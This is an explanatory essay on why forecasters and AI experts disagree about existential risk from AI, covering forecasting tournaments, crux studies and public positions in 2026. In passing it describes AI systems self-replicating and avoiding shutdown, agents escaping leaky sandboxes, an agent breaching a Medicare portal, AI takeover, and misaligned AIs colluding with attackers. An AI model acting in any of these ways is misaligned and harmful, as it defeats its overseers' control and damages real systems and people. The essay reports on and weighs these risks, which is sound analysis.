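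Narayanan and Kapoor think this asymmetry inflates estimates of AI risk. They argue that a forecaster who has only a wide range in mind has good reason to report its higher end. Strictly, the scoring rule rewards her for reporting the average. Suppose she thinks there are nine chances in ten that the risk is one in a million and one chance in ten that it is 10 percent. Her average is about 1 percent, although she thinks the true risk is probably far lower. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median, here one in a million, may be closer to what we mean by her true belief.

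But for most purposes we want the average. If she faced 1,000 such questions and her beliefs were sound, about 10 of the disasters would happen, which matches her average of 1 percent and not her median of one in a million. An insurer who used her median would go bankrupt. The incentive inflates her estimate only if she reports more than her average, and the logarithmic rule lowers her score for that too, though only slightly.

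A harder problem is that skill in forecasting one subject may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a superb record on elections would not make an unexplained forecast of an alien landing believable. A strong record on a thousand questions about coups would leave the same doubt about a forecast of extinction from AI. But a forecaster's answers to those questions could still reveal a general habit, such as that of G, who knew every true probability but refused to write down small ones. A forecaster who rounds up or ignores rare risks in every other subject is likely to do the same with AI.

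### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Long-range forecasts take too long to grade, and no one could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. For its long-run questions, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict what other skilled forecasters will say. The idea is that if everyone else is trying hard to find the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to do the same. When researchers tested the method on forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced results as good as those from ordinary scoring.

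The method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no better way to guess one another's answers than to seek the truth. Both assumptions are reasonable for a pandemic policy, where people who work through the infection data tend to reach similar conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first assumption for AI extinction because they think there is too little evidence for extra effort to uncover. The second has become doubtful since the tournament published its medians, because forecasters in a later round can look them up and stay close to them.

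Suppose a forecaster privately puts the risk at 5 percent but expects the others' median to stay at 1 percent. If her reward depends only on how close she comes to that median, she should say 1 percent. If everyone reasons this way, the median will stay at 1 percent, whatever each of them privately believes. It would have stayed at 10 percent or 0.01 percent if the first round had produced that number instead. Estimates might well cluster more tightly each round, which would look like growing consensus even though nobody had learned anything new about the risk.

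Narayanan and Kapoor raise this as a reason to think the estimates may be too high, but it could just as well keep them too low. Asking for private estimates before anyone sees an earlier median would remove part of the problem. So would applying reciprocal scores only to questions that also have some outcomes to check them against, as the Covid-19 researchers did.

### Timing and danger

A record of short-run forecasts can still help if we use it for the right part of an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably do so again. The risk from AI by some date can be split into a part that depends on such milestones and a part that does not:

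P(disaster) = P(advanced AI) × P(disaster if advanced AI)

Suppose a superforecaster gives a 20 percent chance of advanced AI by 2050 and a 5 percent chance of disaster if it comes. Her overall estimate of disaster is then 1 percent. If her record shows that she has repeatedly expected AI milestones too late, she might raise the chance of advanced AI to 60 percent, which would bring her overall estimate to 3 percent. Even if she became certain that advanced AI was coming, her overall estimate would be only 5 percent.

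Someone else might give advanced AI a 90 percent chance of arriving and a 50 percent chance of causing disaster if it does, for a 45 percent chance of disaster overall. Even if she has predicted every benchmark result since 2022 correctly, that record supports only her 90 percent. It didn't test the 50 percent, which accounts for most of the difference between her and the superforecaster. If people generally differ more about the danger of advanced AI than about when it will arrive, their accuracy on short-run questions should be a very poor guide to how worried they are, as the tournament found.

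## Why do risk researchers still disagree after arguing at length?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, forecasters' short-run accuracy did not indicate who was right about the long run. But the organisers also paid specialists and superforecasters to try to persuade one another over four months, which tested whether argument could resolve their disagreements.

They asked about extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and catastrophe by 2100, defined as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The median estimates below come from a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the organisers, and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion beneath it.

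| Disaster by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |

Superforecasters put the risk from natural and engineered diseases at 0.012 percent for extinction and 1.8 percent for a catastrophe. The organisers asked about diseases in a separate survey because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but only half as likely to cause a catastrophe. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

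The two groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was nearly as large for extinction by nuclear weapons, so part of the gap probably has nothing to do with AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for diseases and nuclear weapons, which counts against the idea that worried forecasters single out AI. This pattern doesn't show that they are right, because it would appear whether they overestimate every rare danger or correctly see that civilisation is fragile.

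The format in which people state small probabilities may also contribute to the disagreement. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, the estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute guessed that the format affected experts and superforecasters less.

Few participants changed their minds, and some later gave mundane reasons for this. Feedback could take more than a week to arrive, and one forecaster had forgotten the details by then. Most team members were anonymous and communicated through written comments. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while working on a dozen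 other questions.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

The organisers tested these complaints in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 22 participants, who were recruited because they disagreed. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were 11 domain experts, recruited through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Over eight weeks, all the participants read, made forecasts, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

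At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 percent. At the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them credited news rather than the sceptics' arguments. AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

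The researchers also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift someone's estimate for 2100. For each candidate, participants estimated the chance of a yes, and the chance of catastrophe after a yes and after a no. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

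In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said the sceptics gave this finding about a 1 percent chance, and would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent if it happened. Suppose a worried forecaster gives it a 25 percent chance, with these invented estimates:

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 |
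| If METR makes the finding | 31% | 1% | 30 |
| If it doesn't | 23% | 0.09% | 22.9 |

If we split the difference between their two forecasts and give the finding a 13 percent chance, the expected gap is

0.13 × 30 + 0.87 × 22.9 ≈ 23.8 points

So the best available evidence would narrow a 25-point gap by about one point. The real result was similar, in that resolving this crux would shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, or about 5 percent.

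The example shows why good cruxes are hard to find. Each person's present estimate is an average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If both people thought the finding equally likely, the expected gap between their estimates would not shrink. Two people can expect to converge only if they disagree about what will happen but roughly agree about what it would imply about the risk.

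The 5 percent figure also depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. A dangerous finding would widen the gap from 24.9 points to 30, but the ratio of the worried forecaster's estimate to the sceptic's would fall from 250 to 31, because the sceptic's estimate would rise about tenfold.

The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AIs do what people intend, and about whether great powers would go to war. The sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and about AIs that visibly sought power. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's economic effects or its progress on most abilities, although people usually argue about these.

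### When, more than whether

Both groups expected powerful AI, defined as AI better than people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that it would arrive by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. The groups also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm within the next 1,000 years, 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

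Some of this agreement comes from asking a different question. The 1,000-year forecast also covered the death of half of humanity and a collapse in human well-being, which need not be existential catastrophes. If the sceptics' 30 percent were spread evenly over the 1,000 years, it would imply about 2.7 percent by 2100, more than 20 times their figure for existential catastrophe. They must therefore expect most of the danger to come later, or most of the harm to be recoverable.

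A survey of the original tournament's participants supports the first reading. It asked for the chance of human extinction on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070:

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI (no assumption about AGI) | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

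Most of the gap disappears when the forecasts extend another century. Many sceptics also considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that a 1 percent risk was high.

### Testing the explanations

Karger concluded that neither poor engagement nor different short-term expectations explained the dispute. That leaves several deeper explanations, which can all be partly true.

The best supported explanation is that people start from different assumptions about how fast the world changes. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics relied on the observation that change is usually slow, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large animals after humans arrived. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta, defended the view that change is slow in Seoul on 12 October 2026. Park (2026), reporting in Korean for iNews24, quotes him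 as saying that AI evolves gradually in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity.

That view has some historical support. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and turned this into a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because a sixfold gap remained even when everyone assumed AGI by 2070.

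People also disagree about the burden of proof. Fisher and Severini think those who expect AI to transform society bear a heavy burden, and those who call this inevitable bear the heaviest. But in the 22-person study, nobody needed to call it inevitable to reach 20 percent, and both sides already expected powerful AI this century. They disagreed about how far to trust a long theoretical argument without a demonstration.

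That difference can have a very large effect. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen in sequence. Someone who gives each a 76 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 0.76⁶, or 19 percent. Someone who gives each 33 percent arrives at 0.13 percent. These are almost exactly the study's two medians, and a moderate disagreement about each step is enough to produce them. Proof that one of the six would happen would raise the estimates only to 25 and 0.39 percent, so no single proof of this kind would bring the two people to agree.

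Sceptics in the tournament doubted particular steps, saying that killing everyone would be extremely difficult and that an AI would gain little by hunting down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that focusing on a single chain of steps overlooks that there are many possible routes to disaster and that an AI might need to succeed only once. The Forecasting Research Institute says it is still an open question whether people who trust long arguments forecast better or worse than people who don't.

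Selection certainly affected who took part in the tournament. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. People who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, so a panel of those specialists will be more worried than the evidence alone would make them. But people who study a danger because they fear it can still be right about it. The superforecasters were selected too, since they qualified on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics, where it is often right to expect little change.

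Worry is also common among AI researchers who don't specialise in safety. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The tendency of worried people to go into safety research can't explain that result, though the more worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

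Worried people often say that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI specialists for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. One treated AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other as an agent that might resist. The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety theory. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, and 63 percent of all respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name.

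This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme. The scepticism may have led to the unfamiliarity, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so sceptics could make a similar complaint about them. Concern and scepticism also overlapped. Since 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent said that people overstate those risks, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

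The 22-person study tests more directly whether sceptics disagree because they don't know the arguments. Its sceptics spent weeks on the arguments and could summarise them well, but their median forecast barely changed. So unfamiliarity may explain casual scepticism but not the scepticism of people who have studied the arguments.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers described his earlier casual scepticism in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). In January 2025 he had argued to Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now considers this one of the first objections people think of, and one that already has well-known answers. Reading more has made him take the problem more seriously, but he is still far too uncertain to recommend any position.

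Finally, people trust their own side. In both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether members' own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal important news, although they couldn't rule out conformity.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that disagreement in the tournament may have persisted because participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimates do suggest that these people misjudged opinion outside their own circle. The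 pattern in their forecasts is ambiguous, because anyone who thinks that only very advanced AI is dangerous should also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later.

Distrust can also affect how people read new evidence, and a demonstration can settle an argument only if both sides agree on what it shows. The sceptics of 2023 said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. In autumn 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents went rogue, LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the enclosures meant to isolate an AI during a test. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), he also called effective altruism "super toxic".

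### Positions at the end of 2026

In his dispute with Yudkowsky in late 2021, Paul Christiano expected gradual change. On 9 November 2026, he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military.

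Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he put the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI companies did not slow down. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that his three-year estimate of near 50 percent assumes the companies take no proactive steps. A steady 10 percent a year would add up to only 27 percent over three years, so his three-year estimate implies a higher yearly risk.

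*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) lists, among the board member's reasons, the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. New evidence about AI's abilities seems to have changed his view more than months of debate changed the views of most people in the tournament.

In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he personally saw a more than 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. Franzen (2026) reports this estimate in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

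The sceptics were just as firm. On 10 September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the idea that AI might kill everyone by 2030, but insisted that many other risks were real (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026). On 1 October LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

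The psychologist Steven Pinker called most AI extinction scenarios preposterous in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (26 September 2026). He argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow until it becomes all-powerful, and that any intelligent system is good at some problems, bad at others, and able to learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that each generation of GPT models had been more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense of the word, and that Pinker had repeatedly doubted the next improvement. That is a fair criticism of Pinker's forecasts of capability, but it does not show how dangerous a more capable AI would be. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (23 November 2026), Pinker noted that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one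 in three.

Some of these people are forecasting different events. Someone could agree with Marcus that extinction by 2030 is absurd and with Hubinger that the risk over ten years exceeds 10 percent, if most of the danger comes in the later years. The takeover Christiano forecasts might leave many people alive. Definitions of "catastrophic" vary even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took further precautions. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic in that survey, whereas the tournament's definition required more than 800 million deaths.

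### Whether to meet in the middle

Forecasters who have the same facts, similar skill and separate sources of error should move to the average of their forecasts when they disagree. Two surveyors who measure the same field with equally good instruments and get different answers should do the same, because neither has any reason to prefer her own figure.

The middle is the wrong place if each person knows something the other doesn't. Suppose a disease affects 1 patient in 100, and two doctors run different tests on the same patient. Both tests come back positive, and each result is ten times as likely if the patient is ill. Each doctor, knowing only her own result, puts the chance of illness at about 9 percent, and so does their average. But if they pool the results, the odds become

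1/99 × 10 × 10 = 100/99

which is about 50 percent. The participants in the 22-person study had shared their arguments for weeks, so this hardly applies to them. It might apply to people inside AI companies who have seen evidence that outsiders haven't.

The number of people who agree can also mislead. If the errors of n people have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

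n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, eleven people are worth fewer than two. Worried researchers who read the same essays, and superforecasters who have discussed questions together for years, both deserve some discount of this kind.

An average can also describe a position that nobody holds. If 11 worried people say 20 percent and 11 sceptics say 0.12 percent, the mean is about 10 percent, but that figure reflects the decision to recruit equal numbers of each. With two worried people and 20 sceptics, the mean would be 1.9 percent.

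Ten percent may still be the right number to use in a bet for someone who thinks each side is equally likely to be right. But she should expect to move to one side or the other as she learns more, and she has a strong reason to find out which. Someone who says 10 percent because a well-understood process produces disasters at that rate has no such reason, yet the two estimates look the same when people report only the average.

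Giving some weight to the opposing view changes a low estimate proportionally much more than a high one. If a sceptic at 0.1 percent decides there is a one in ten chance that the right figure is 20 percent, her estimate rises about twentyfold, to 2 percent. If a worried forecaster at 20 percent gives the sceptic's figure the same chance of being right, her estimate falls only to 18 percent. If a final estimate of 0.12 percent is a weighted average of this kind, it implies less than a 0.6 percent chance that the concerned group's 20 percent is right, because 0.6 percent of 20 percent is already 0.12 percent.

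Sceptics may be right to treat the existence of a group predicting disaster from AI as weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because many technologies have attracted such groups. This argument works best against people who entered the field because they were afraid, and less well against the 2024 survey, in which more than half of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a comparable disaster. Most of those researchers had presumably entered the field to build AI, not to warn about it. To keep an estimate near 0.12 percent, a sceptic needs some reason to think that they would have answered that way even if AI were safe.

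## Is it a double standard to fear AI and welcome other technologies?

Some of the people most worried about AI support technologies that frighten others. In one article, the AI Futures Project, whose members include Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, says AI could be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced. It also regrets that earlier generations "sabotaged the nuclear power that we had", because more reactors would now help against climate change. But opponents of nuclear power also warned of disasters that nobody could rule out, so a critic can fairly ask why such a warning should count for more when it is about AI.

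A forecaster is consistent if she gives the same kind of evidence the same weight whatever the technology. She doesn't have to fear all technologies equally. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 in 100 new technologies cause a disaster. Of the disastrous ones, 60 percent can spread by themselves after release, compared with 10 percent of the harmless ones. Here is how she would judge a new microbe and a new alloy:

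| | Microbe | Alloy |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of disaster | 1 to 19 | 1 to 19 |
| Can it spread by itself? | Yes | No |
| Likelihood ratio | 60/10 = 6 | 40/90 = 0.44 |
| Posterior odds | 6 to 19 | 0.44 to 19 |
| Probability of disaster | 24% | 2.3% |

Her estimates differ by a factor of ten, but she started from one base rate and asked the same question about both.

Suppose that 60 percent of dangerous products and 10 percent of harmless ones fail a laboratory safety test. A reactor component and an AI both fail it. A forecaster who had put the chance of danger at 5 percent for each raises her estimate for the reactor component to 24 percent but leaves the AI at 5, because "it was only a laboratory test". She has used a likelihood ratio of 6 for the component and 1 for the AI, based only on the name of the product. A worried forecaster who dismisses a modified crop's failure on the test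 but is alarmed by the AI's makes the same mistake in reverse.

Different weights can still be fair if she can state the reason for them without naming the technology. Testers may spend weeks trying to trick an AI into misbehaving, and perhaps half of all harmless AIs would fail. The ratio is then 60/50, or 1.2, and a failure raises the estimate only from 5 to 5.9 percent. But a reactor component that testers had attacked just as hard should also get a ratio of 1.2.

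### Isolated demands for rigor

Scott Alexander described this fault in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), an essay on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. The Greek philosopher Heraclitus held that nobody can step into the same river twice. Alexander imagines him as a cattle rustler in the Old West who tells angry ranchers that a cow is always changing and so is no longer the one they bought. But when he wants the bank to return his own deposit, he believes in lasting identity like everyone else. His theory may be good philosophy, but he applies it only to other people's property.

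In another of Alexander's examples, an official rejects a study that supports a minimum wage because its statistical evidence is too weak. He rejects a stronger study because it shows only a correlation, and a huge randomised trial because researchers might have left contrary results unpublished. These objections are all sensible, but he then accepts a statistically insignificant trend in six Ohio restaurants as proof that minimum wages do harm. His bias becomes visible only when we compare what he rejects with what he accepts. Alexander does not object to a statistician who is equally strict about all evidence.

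The AI Futures Project says Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a double standard. They reject probabilities of AI extinction because there is no good reference class or precise model for it, yet they worry that AI will erode social trust and entrench discrimination, which nobody can model precisely either. They could answer that they don't assign probabilities to these harms, and that the Industrial Revolution provides real examples of social upheaval. That defence is reasonable, but it only establishes a difference of degree. Social harms have more precedents than extinction does, so forecasts of them need less supporting argument.

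Narayanan and Kapoor also try to separate "speculative" risks, which research might show to be zero, from others. One example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether it was on course to hit. Narayanan and Kapoor say a 10 percent chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because it mostly reflects a future that nobody can know yet. They count catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions, as a speculative risk.

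The distinction is less clear than that, because facts that somebody already knows, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could also greatly change the odds of nuclear war. The AI Futures Project adds that the middle half of forecasts on the website Metaculus put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 between 16 and 40 percent, so those odds are hardly objective. A risk is also no smaller because research could resolve the uncertainty about it, and a 2 percent chance of impact was a good reason to keep watching the asteroid.

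Steven Pinker calls Alexander's estimate that AI has a 25 to 30 percent chance of killing everyone "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Hollis Robbins's (2026) satire of their exchange. That objection is fair from anyone who also gives no weight to President Kennedy's odds of nuclear war in 1962. Someone who takes Kennedy's figure seriously but dismisses Alexander's needs to explain what Kennedy had that Alexander lacks. Kennedy was watching two armed governments in an actual crisis, which is a reason to treat the two estimates differently, but that reason concerns the evidence behind them rather than the practice of putting numbers on such risks.

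### Each side expects a trend to break

The charge of inconsistency can apply to trends as well as to single pieces of evidence, because each side seems to trust the trend that supports its view. Worried forecasters expect AI's abilities to keep growing, but they also expect an end to the long record of people surviving and controlling their inventions. Many sceptics expect that record to continue and the growth in abilities to stall.

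But sometimes two trends can't both continue. Suppose the water behind a 20-metre dam has risen from empty by a metre a year for 15 years. Someone who knew only that the valley below had stayed dry for those 15 years could use the Lindy rule and give a 60 percent chance of at least ten more dry years. Someone who had measured the water and assumed it would keep rising at that rate would expect a flood in five years.

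The best defence of the worried side is that people may have kept control of their inventions because no invention could make plans against them. If so, the record should hold only until one can. The AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who says a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, in which case nothing will. On this view, success in controlling machines that don't plan is poor evidence about controlling one that does.

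The defence depends on knowing roughly how high the dam is, meaning how capable AI must become before it is dangerous. Alexander told Pinker that nobody has a compelling argument for putting the ceiling on AI's abilities at any particular point. By that standard, nobody has a compelling argument for where the danger begins either. Anyone who forecasts disaster by a given date must estimate that level, which a chart of AI's abilities doesn't show.

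Sceptics also have a good defence, which is that methods of controlling AI can improve as its capabilities grow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen, partly with AI's help. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so their argument doesn't depend on progress stalling. Google, for instance, has used language models to find security flaws in open-source software before attackers do. The AI Futures Project replies that using AI for defence won't work if the defending AIs are also misaligned, because they might strike a deal with the attackers.

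The charge does fit sceptics who predict that AI will fall short. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that enlarging today's language models won't come close. Pinker's own forecasts of this kind have done badly. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes, but GPT-4 solved the problem easily. In October 2026, Alexander reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

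Newport could answer with Erdil's point that extrapolation works badly for abilities AIs don't yet have. That is true, but it supports wide uncertainty more than confidence that progress will stall. Anyone who has wrongly predicted either a stall or a disaster for several models in a row should trust their next prediction of the same kind less.

Forecasts that extend a growth trend can also fail, as those that expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture did. The AI Futures Project prefers to cite Covid. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new virus. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that the world seldom changes quickly and that such curves rarely continue, even if they couldn't say what would stop this one. Cowen leaned towards the growthers, who were right.

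Three years later, Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted Pinker's complaint that discussions of AI as an existential threat are "unmoored" from subjects including the history of technology. Cowen, who co-writes the blog, said his own view was not far from Pinker's. He had relied on the growth curve for Covid but on the historical record for AI, which looks like a double standard.

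Fearing AI while welcoming other technologies need not be a double standard. By March 2020 Covid had killed about 3,000 people, so it was clear that more infections would mean more deaths. People can observe AI's abilities growing, but nobody has observed that growth cause a catastrophe. Covid is therefore a good precedent for expecting the growth to continue, but a poor one for expecting it to end in disaster. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. It asks only that people not treat deep uncertainty about a danger as certainty that they are safe.

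### The dispute over normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case for treating AI like other inventions. They argue mainly that AI will take time to have its full effect, though by "normal" they don't mean minor. Researchers devise a new method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. Electric dynamos did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the large gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

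Narayanan and Kapoor see the same slowness in AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project counters with surveys in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. These figures don't conflict, because the surveys count users, and a doctor who asks one question a week is a user. Hours are the better measure for forecasting job losses, but a few users are enough to create some other dangers, and the AI Futures Project is mostly concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about catastrophe.

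Narayanan and Kapoor also expect careless companies to fail. Of four self-driving car developers, Waymo had the best safety record and did best commercially, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was closing down. The two argue that a robot that broke traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips quickly would likewise never get a more important job. The AI Futures Project counters with the example of Grok, a chatbot that began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. Its makers withdrew it briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market discipline worked much less well on social media, where blame is harder to assign than it is for a car crash.

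The two groups disagree most about the loop of self-improvement that the AI Futures Project expects. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this loop would not lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the system. For example, drug trials take time, and hospitals have to agree to use the software. The other side thinks a sufficiently capable AI could get round such limits, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. The history of electricity can't settle this question, because electricity had no ability to persuade people.

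One can also agree with only half of their case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* answers a critic who thinks AI's effect on the economy looks normal so far but its risks don't. Their guide accepts that this position is coherent, since the arguments about jobs and about safety hardly overlap. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) instead separates the direction AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go. A person could expect AIs to automate AI research eventually but see no good evidence that they will do it within a few years.

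ITIF argues that AI is evolutionary because its ideas are old. Alan Turing wrote about algorithms in the 1930s, neural networks date from the 1940s, and machine learning dates from the 1950s. Recent progress came from more data and cheaper computing, not from a fundamental breakthrough. ITIF therefore expects people to manage the risks as they managed earlier ones, through gradual changes in rules and practice.

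The atomic bomb developed gradually from earlier ideas too. Physicists discovered radioactivity in 1896, the atomic nucleus in 1911, the neutron in 1932 and fission in 1938, and the bomb that followed in 1945 could destroy a city. A long history of ideas therefore can't show that a technology is safe. ITIF's record of success also comes from general-purpose technologies such as electricity and telecommunications, which people kept and spread because they were so useful. The record would be less reassuring if it included weapons.

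### Five features and the evidence of 2026

AI deserves special treatment only if its features justify it. Writers who worry about AI mostly mention five: it can act on its own, it is fast, it is easy to copy, it may resist correction, and it may help build its successor.

The evidence is strongest that AI can act on its own. By November 2026 the newest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In September, news outlets reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. The writer Zack Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, thinks the breach revealed a mundane danger, and that AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse. He has a point, because badly secured software would lead to incidents like this whether or not AIs will ever seek power. The breach is therefore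 only modest evidence for a takeover, though it is direct evidence that AI agents can damage real systems.

AIs also work much faster than people on most tasks they can do. Narayanan and Kapoor think this rarely matters outside games like chess. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and supervise the rest. The AI Futures Project instead has in mind a workforce of AIs that are as able as the brightest humans, run many times faster, and can be mass-produced.

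Nobody disputes that a company can run the same AI model on as many computers as it can afford. But the sceptics in the 22-person study thought it very unlikely that testers would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself against its owners' wishes and avoid being shut down.

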